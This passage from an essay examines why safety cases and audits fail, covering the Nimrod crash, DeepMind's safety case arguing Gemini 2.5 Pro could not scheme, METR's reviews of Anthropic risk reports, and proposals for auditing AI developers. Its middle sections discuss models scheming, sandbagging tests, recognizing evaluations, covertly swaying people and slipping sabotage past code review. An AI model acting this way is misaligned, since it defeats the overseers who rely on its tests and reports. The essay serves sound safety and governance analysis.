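Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling, run back into a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. If so, the danger lay in the design, and every part may have worked as intended. Engineers had introduced the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, an extra air-conditioning system in about 1979 and permanent refueling equipment in about 1989.

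A safety case was supposed to find this sort of flaw, and British regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. The review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organizations handled the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

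BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, listed as H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

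The Nimrod's safety case could not have passed in 2004 under the US Army's rule that an unmeasured area gets the worst grade. The gaps were visible in the reports, but the author did not point them out and the people who signed did not look for them.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork that recorded what they already believed. Because they did not doubt the conclusion, they could see an open hazard as merely unfinished paperwork.

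Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refueling equipment was only about 12 years old when BAE Systems began the work, and the air force was using the fleet more heavily than before. There had also been warnings. Earlier service had shown that fuel could escape from the relevant valve during refueling, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

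In 1998, an airworthiness review team had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safe standards. Critics called its report "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. The warning was a kind of defeater, and the critics dismissed it by disparaging the people who raised it.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the safety case that crews or mechanics could have corrected:

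| Statement in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition on others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

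If the predicted leak rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. The error about fire suppression may have done further harm, because anyone who believed it had less reason to ask how likely a fire was. Few of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base knew that the safety case existed.

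### How far one crash supports the general worry

Cost cutting was a cause as well as overconfidence. The project team's parent organization had orders to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years, and Haddon-Cave found that this distracted the team's leaders from the safety case. He also judged that BAE Systems had deliberately kept silent about the open hazards, which is a different fault from confirmation bias. The company said in response to the review that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The project team's leader, however, told the inquest that there had been mistakes in the hazard assessment, according to Army Technology.

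This safety case received such close scrutiny only because the aircraft was lost, so it can't show how often such cases are too favorable. But Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which reviews safety cases as a regulator, has found others that assert safety without arguing for it or overlook major hazards. The Military Aviation Authority's summary of those findings gives no figures.

In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable, though he also said that they tended to give the answer the customer wanted. His review recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for crews and mechanics. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety.

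An AI developer that writes its own safety case already follows part of this advice, and its staff know the model far better than BAE Systems knew how the Nimrod was used from day to day. But an air crew has a strong reason to want an honest assessment because it will be on board, while most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work for its developer.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

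In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The DeepMind team argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. They did not try to prove that its goals were good, which is very hard.

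They argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it has accurate information about itself and its surroundings and can use it. They also claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

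The DeepMind team set a high bar for stealth by comparing the model to employees. They argued that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, they relied on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the evidence. In most of the awareness tests, it had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the hardest stealth tests and did not reliably pass the awareness tests.

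*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield had helped invent the method they used, so their standard was not neutral. They also deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the safety case.

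They still thought the DeepMind team had designed the tests thoughtfully, and they commended the decision to release them publicly. The argument was also more open about its structure and some of its weaknesses than most public arguments for deploying an AI model.

The DeepMind team had already raised 10 of the 20 defeaters listed in the review. They had acknowledged, for example, that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, and that it might act too fast for people to supervise. So the team did look for defeaters and, unlike BAE Systems, disclosed what they found. But they still expected their conclusion to hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why those risks were acceptable. Confirmation bias can affect how much weight an author gives to an objection as well as whether the author notices it.

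Five of the 10 defeaters the reviewers added concern help a model might get from its surroundings. A model with poor situational awareness could still learn about its situation if an employee pasted the details into a prompt, or if it could store notes between sessions.

### What the safety case left undefined

The DeepMind team did not define "severe harm". Another DeepMind paper described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed to know what a claim ruled out before they could assess it, so they set their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

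It was also unclear what system the claim covered. The tests mainly examined the model by itself, but employees might use it with software tools, stored memory and access to company code. The reviewers' own outline of such a system had 11 parts, including the model and the human supervisors.

The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which employees would use the model or who would supervise it. The term could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. The difference matters because a faulty change to Android could reach billions of phones, while one to a DeepMind experiment might waste a week of work.

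These gaps made the test results harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

The awareness tests also overlapped. Nine of the 11 depended on spotting the configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model with real situational awareness had a 30 percent chance of failing each distinct test, it would fail 11 independent tests about once in 560,000 tries, but it would fail three about once in 37. A reader who saw 11 failures could easily overestimate the evidence that the model lacked situational awareness.

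In one of the stealth tests, however, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35 and 56 percent of the time.

### Whether accidents can refute a claim about sabotage

The reviewers criticized the comparison with employees most directly. A diagram in the safety case included the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and listed "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found no formal threat modeling or worked examples, only a short paragraph asserting the claim.

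They offered two main counterexamples, neither of which required exceptional stealth. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

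Both were accidents, while the safety case is about a model that does harm on purpose. The objection still applies, because the same lines of code can be a mistake or an act of sabotage. Checks that miss a faulty update from an honest engineer will also miss the same update from a saboteur. The saboteur needs the technical skill to know that the fault is there, but only has to hide the motive.

However, the accidents do not show how easily somebody could do this deliberately. Companies install a huge number of updates, and very few cause a disaster. An accident could happen at any of these companies, but a saboteur has to find a fault that will get past the checks at a particular one. To do damage more than once, the saboteur would also have to stay undetected through the investigation that followed the first attack.

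Knight Capital's accident cost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not count as severe. CrowdStrike's passes that threshold, but the DeepMind team could reply that crashed computers did not significantly harm humanity. Because the team set no threshold for significant harm, nobody can prove them wrong.

An appendix to the review mentions a third case, the French bank Société Générale, which fits better because it involved deliberate deception. In 2008, the bank lost about €4.9 billion, well above the reviewers' threshold, on bets that one of its traders had hidden from it. Ordinary oversight failed to prevent the loss. But the trader had to hide the bets, so the case also partly supports the DeepMind team.

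The counterexamples therefore refute the unqualified claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, if a $2 billion loss counts as severe. They weaken but do not refute the narrower claim that deliberate sabotage takes exceptional stealth. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have sabotaged anything.

A developer could get better evidence by testing its own oversight, much as the US Army tests battalions against a trained opponent. Trusted staff could plant 100 faults in code awaiting review, count how many the reviewers miss, and remove them all before anyone uses the code. If the reviewers missed 20, a model that tried to insert 10 similar faults would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one past them, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody intervened after catching the first. An alarm that prompts staff to intervene after a failed attempt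 might therefore protect the company more than a slightly better reviewer would.

### An expiry date without conditions

The DeepMind team limited their safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. They did not specify what change in the model or its use would make the case invalid sooner. This matters because developers constantly try to make their models better at planning and at understanding people, and both abilities could help a model scheme. A developer may therefore weaken its own safety case by improving its model, whereas the Nimrod became more dangerous as it aged and became harder to maintain.

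Barrett and colleagues recommended that developers list the events that would require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or wider use within the company. They also wanted developers to keep monitoring for signs that the argument no longer held.

The safety case was meant to be valid for four months, which ended in about September 2025. The review is dated April 2026, too late to influence any decision the safety case had supported in that period. A faster review would have required DeepMind to supply the missing definitions at the start, since the reviewers spent part of their time writing their own.

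It is unclear whether the safety case supported any decision. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public report, cites it and reports that an experimental version of the model from March 2025 had not reached an alert threshold. Google's framework also allowed a public release only after the company had judged such results acceptable. But the September 2025 version of the framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the safety case was about internal use. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the release or was only research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which is a harsh test for an exploratory paper. The DeepMind team do not appear to have published a reply.

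British lawmakers had already objected to Google's delay in publishing safety information about the release and to a "minimal" model card that lacked substantive detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google DeepMind responded that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments.

The reviewers' remedy for the confusion takes little effort. They want each safety case to name the decision it supports and to make clear whether it is a justification for deployment or a research exercise.

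## Who appoints, pays and staffs the checkers

Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's argument about scheming and found problems that its authors had missed. But they had no say over any release, and they finished after the argument had expired. A reviewer's influence depends on who chooses and pays them, what they may see, whether a bad finding can block a decision, and whether anyone else can read that finding. The military has tried many combinations of these arrangements, and some failed for reasons largely unrelated to the checkers' skill.

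### Superiors, inspectors and Congress's auditors

A battalion's nearest checker is the headquarters directly above it. That headquarters can examine the battalion's records and ask for corrections, but its own commander looks better if the battalion looks good. Outsiders never see its objections. In the Marine aviation audit, officials at this level admitted that they gave the reports only a cursory review.

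Inspectors general are more detached. Each service has its own, who works for that service's leaders. The President nominates the Defense Department's inspector general, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the office publishes many of its audits. GAO is more independent still, because it works for Congress, which funds it. The President nominates GAO's head after a congressional commission recommends names, and the Senate confirms the nominee.

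Neither office can change a rating. The Pentagon rejected the changes GAO proposed after its battalion study and again after its 2011 review. The services eventually made the 2011 changes, so a published finding can still have an effect years later. Outside audits are also infrequent, so a commander who inflates a rating has little reason to expect one soon. Nobody independent evaluated the Afghan rating system until it was nearly five years old.

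### The teams that validated Afghan battalions

The coalition in Afghanistan had a checker that could block a rating. Before an Afghan army battalion could be rated CM1, a Validation Transition Team had to examine it. The teams were supposed to apply one standard across the country, which the mentors could not do. According to SIGAR, team officials warned that battalions often had so few soldiers present in the field that one might be only as strong as a company, which is normally a quarter or a third of a battalion's fighting force.

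The teams worked for the headquarters that ran the ratings. By February 2010, the coalition had moved four of the seven teams to its training mission. That mission needed people. Two months later, the command responsible for it had only 52 percent of its planned staff. A headquarters short of trainers can weaken its checks without meaning to, because it looks for people it can spare and a team that mostly delays good news is easy to reassign.

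The coalition never validated police units independently, and after the transfers SIGAR doubted that the coalition had the resources to start. A developer could make a similar transfer before a launch by asking the engineers who attack its safeguards to help finish the product. The written safety process would stay the same, but fewer people would be available to carry it out.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

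The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an office that checks weapons rather than units. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the services that want the weapons. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. It cannot cancel a weapon, but its annual reports to Congress on the test results can make buying a bad one embarrassing.

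In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office on May 27 to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order required that staff losing their jobs be notified within seven days and that contractor support end within the same period. It also put the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation in charge of the office. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

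Before the order, the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It later regained some posts, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 in January 2026. The recovery varied by team, with the cyber assessment team back to 9 of its original 10 posts and the land warfare team at 5 of its original 19.

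The number of weapons programs that the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. In some cases, the office decided that it no longer needed to watch. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programs for every authorized civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the cuts. (These posts include administrative staff.)

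Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both. When the contractors left, the office also lost access to the contractor-run central store of test data for about two months. According to GAO, staff warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a flawed weapon reaching troops. Some of the evidence comes from people who had just lost most of their colleagues and might be expected to oppose the cuts, but the staffing figures and the loss of data don't depend on their opinion. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because an understaffed office will find fewer flaws.

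The Pentagon gave GAO technical comments on the draft, which GAO incorporated, but did not publish a rebuttal. Hegseth had defended the general approach in November 2025, when he announced wider changes to how the military buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is reasonable, since a soldier waiting three more years for a better radio is also in danger. But it works only if someone can tell which weapons are risky, and the office that does this had lost more than half its staff. It had also missed a congressional deadline for reporting how the cuts affected its testing.

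The reorganization cut the office's deputy director posts, which had carried a civilian rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general. Lower-ranking staff took over the deputies' duties while keeping their old jobs. A general who wants to skip a test may find it easier to overrule them, whatever independence the law gives the office.

### Public reports behind an access card

By the end of July 2026, the test office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. In a letter to Hegseth, two Democratic lawmakers called this an apparent attempt to avoid disclosing whether expensive weapons work (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said access was restricted because foreign adversaries could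 use AI tools to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses.

That danger is plausible, because AI systems are good at piecing together scattered facts. But the department had already published years of these reports, and anyone could have copied them. The watchdog group POGO found in mid-August that the files were still on the same site and only the links were gone. The removal therefore inconvenienced ordinary readers more than foreign intelligence services.

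The office remained legally independent throughout, but the Secretary could still cut its staff and restrict who could read its work, even though the Secretary's department runs the programs the office judges. A safety team inside an AI developer has less protection, since no law gives it a separate way to report to Congress.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Hiring an outside firm avoids some of these problems but creates another if the firm depends on its client for money. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

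Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

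Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Low prices explain part of the problem. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random to stay under the old system. For the other half, they made four changes:

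- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

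Near the end, they also sent unannounced checkers to plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that checkers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

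"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the checkers found that 59 percent exceeded it.

The cluster just under the limit looks like Hull's units with 90 to 93 percent of their equipment, but those units really had the equipment, while many of the auditors had apparently made up their numbers. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the checkers found, perhaps because writing down a safe-looking figure was cheaper than measuring a low one. The old system therefore identified neither the best plants nor the worst.

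Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that it still reported higher pollution where the plant was not paying, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants normally differ), and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

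Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since a plant could secretly add to its auditor's central payment if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeated measurements would do little if a lenient auditor still won more business. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from the random assignment. Some false reporting continued under the package, as the 39 percent in the table shows.

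Auditors of AI models could copy much of this, but random repeat checks would do more to keep them honest about tests and records than about the judgments they draw from them. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and get close to the true answer. It can also rerun a model's benchmark or check whether a filter was switched on. But no measurement it could repeat would establish that a model will never help anyone build a weapon.

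There are also far fewer AI developers than textile plants. In Gujarat, one audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that invented readings at all 15 would have about a 96 percent chance of at least one repeat visit. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would have a 36 percent chance. To get the same deterrent, a regulator would have to repeat most of the auditor's work, or at least a sample from every audit.

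### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the most advanced AI developers. Auditors would use confidential material to check a company's safety and security claims, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company and not only its released models, because an unreleased model can do harm inside the company or be stolen.

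Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organization. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally possible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

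Suppose a developer claims that a filter screened every conversation in June. An auditor with little access might read the developer's summary and try some requests. One with more access could read the original logs and interview the engineers. To rule out deception, an auditor would also need a way to detect whether anyone had altered the logs before handing them over. All three might conclude that the filter was running, but a reader should trust the third conclusion much more, which is why each conclusion needs a level attached.

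Several proposals address the faults of the Gujarat system. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to clients and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want someone to explore payment methods that make auditors less dependent on clients, though their main recommendations do not choose one.

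They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the nonprofit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat, but it would not change who pays the auditors. Duflo and colleagues discuss the 2002 law that put company auditors under such a body, and say they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

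The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess AI systems, which could get more work from a wider market for audits. People who do this work know most about its obstacles, so their interest in the outcome is no reason to dismiss the proposal. But their estimate of how useful audits would be deserves the same suspicion as a developer's estimate of its own safety.

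### What METR could see and say

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in 2025. It relies on donations rather than fees from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see unpublished material.

In its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might have recognized some of the tests of its behavior, and it noted minor misbehavior that those tests had not detected. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can sensibly use this evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

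METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows in more detail what an outsider can find. It examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

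The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40 percent chance that the model had reached the threshold, the survey would still have recorded no one who thought it had. Employees also read in the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading was about abilities "we don't expect to see".

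Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

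No outsider could have found the miscounted answer from the published report. Anthropic had reviewed the report internally, but the mistake was still there when METR finished its review. METR expected Anthropic to correct it. It published one version of its review for the report as received and another that allowed for the correction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the company.

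Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or remove any text, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto awkward. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Until agreements change, readers can't be sure that harsh reviews are as likely to be published as mild ones.

METR had better terms in another pilot, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and confidential evidence about AI agents at work inside the companies. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also states that, except where noted, the companies had not withheld anything else important to the report's conclusions. A statement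 like this lets an outside evaluator keep evidence confidential while still informing readers how much the omissions matter.

| Checker | Chosen by | Paid by | Can see | Can block? | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next headquarters | The service | The service | Unit's reports and records | Can ask for corrections | No |
| GAO | President and Senate, for its head | Congress | Records and interviews, some classified | No | Yes, except classified parts |
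| Afghan validation teams | Coalition | Coalition | The battalion | Yes, for the top rating | No |
| Operational test office | President and Senate, for its director | Defense Department's budget | Weapons test data | No | Yes, until mid-2026 |
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, on dates set in advance | No | To the regulator |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Lottery | Central fund | The same | No | To the regulator |
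| METR, on Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Donors | What Anthropic shares | No | Yes, unless Anthropic vetoes it |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can also ask for an outside review of a risk report. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and wishes it had. A request from the trust would at least take the choice away from the managers who wrote the report.

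### What the law and the White House accord require

California, New York and the European Union regulate AI developers more through disclosure than through audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe how they use outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It does not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

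The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring an outside check. Developers that sign it promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if they search properly and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable, but it means that a shortage of evaluators, which already weakens the audits, can also excuse developers from having them.

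In the United States, a voluntary agreement now goes further than the state laws. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

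Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are due. An auditor who starts work in the first week of January would have to use the company's own rules or invent some. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The accord could still be a real improvement for a company that has never let an outsider see its records, and the standards could yet specify what auditors must see and publish.

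### Whether outside checks are worth the trouble

There may not be enough qualified people. METR did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early warning for other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Six large companies looking for auditors in the same month will make the shortage worse, and many of the people who understand these models already work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia, so that one supplies biologists and another security engineers. This would give each audit a wider range of expertise, but it would not increase the total number of experts.

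Outsiders are also a security risk. A reviewer who can read a developer's attack methods could leak them, and each copy of a model gives thieves another target. Developers can reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality. Some secrecy will remain, and the Pentagon's test reports show that outsiders struggle to tell when a security concern is a pretext.

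Delay is a stronger objection. METR's review of the research claims ran from March 6 to April 27, 2026, more than seven weeks. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and the conclusions did not cover Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview. Making every release wait seven weeks would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues instead propose occasional deep audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automatic monitoring and shorter reviews for new models and serious incidents. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically once its main assumptions stop being true, which would have helped with the police of Baghlan-e Jadid.

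The experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence that auditors who depend on their clients bias their reports in the clients' favor. The companies in the White House accord could pay into a common fund and let a neutral body assign the auditors. There are few audit firms, and the body might have to exclude some that had already worked for the client. If only two remained, a lottery would do little to randomize the choice, but the auditor's fee would still not depend on pleasing the company.

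An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. QinetiQ's signature made the Nimrod safety case look independently checked, although QinetiQ's staff had not read the reports. A company could easily misuse METR's careful verdict too, by truthfully announcing that METR agreed the risk was very low and leaving out that METR thought the company had failed to show it. Stating the level of assurance next to the conclusion would make this harder, as would requiring anyone who quotes the verdict to also quote the auditor's opinion of the evidence.

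## Pressure to certify early

Even a careful check can make no difference if the people who receive the result badly want to go ahead. For example, the US Navy had a list of which ship crews in Japan were behind on their certifications, but it kept sending them to sea.

### Ships with no time set aside for training

A cruiser or destroyer needs a separate certification for each of its mission areas, such as navigation, seamanship and air defense. The ship's captain does not award these certifications. The crew earns them by carrying out set exercises in front of assessors from an Afloat Training Group. Certifications expire, and ships based in Japan were due to renew them every 24 months.

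In January 2015, 7 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had, and more than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, reports these figures.

The crews had fallen behind because their schedules left out training. The Navy planned for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States to spend 26 percent of their time on it. It planned no training time for those based in Japan, which were to spend two-thirds of their time deployed and one-third in maintenance. Crews there had to "train on the margins", fitting training in when they could. GAO had pointed this out in 2015, and the Pentagon had agreed to fix it, but in August 2017 officials were still reviewing the new schedules.

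Between 1998 and 2017 the US Navy shrank from 333 ships to 277 while keeping about 100 deployed overseas, so each ship had to do more. The Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the cruisers and destroyers of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, averaged 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Requests for ships came from several sources, and nobody consistently ranked them, so every task became a priority.

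Army company commanders whose required training would have taken more days than the year has often reported that they had completed all of it. A destroyer's crew could not so easily report training it hadn't done, because outside assessors ran the exercises. Lapsed certifications therefore stayed on the record, and the Navy needed another way to keep its ships at sea.

### How a waiver became paperwork

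The Navy had a procedure for ships with expired certifications, which were meant to be rare. The captain wrote a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan, which had to describe what was preventing certification, the dangers of sailing without it, steps to reduce those dangers, and how the ship would get certified. Headquarters was then supposed to decide whether the ship could safely do the job.

By 2017, nearly every US Navy ship in Japan had at least one expired certification, and there was a plan for each lapse. Almost all the plans for ships based at Yokosuka listed lack of training time as the cause and a later training date as the remedy, which did not reduce the risk for ships that sailed before then. Putting an experienced navigator on the bridge might have reduced it, but the Navy found that the plans had become an "administrative acknowledgement" of the lapses, without a real evaluation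 of the danger.

Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second-ranking officer, told Congress that the growing number of waivers was "not against the rules" but below the standard the Navy should accept. WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017) also reports that Congressman Joe Courtney wanted to know who was approving them. Plans went up the chain of command for approval, so several people could each have assumed that someone else had weighed the risk.

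Moran admitted he had wrongly assumed that the ships in Japan were the best trained because they were always operating. The ships had mostly completed their missions without serious accidents, which encouraged this belief, and each safe voyage made the next waiver look more reasonable.

### The Fitzgerald and the McCain

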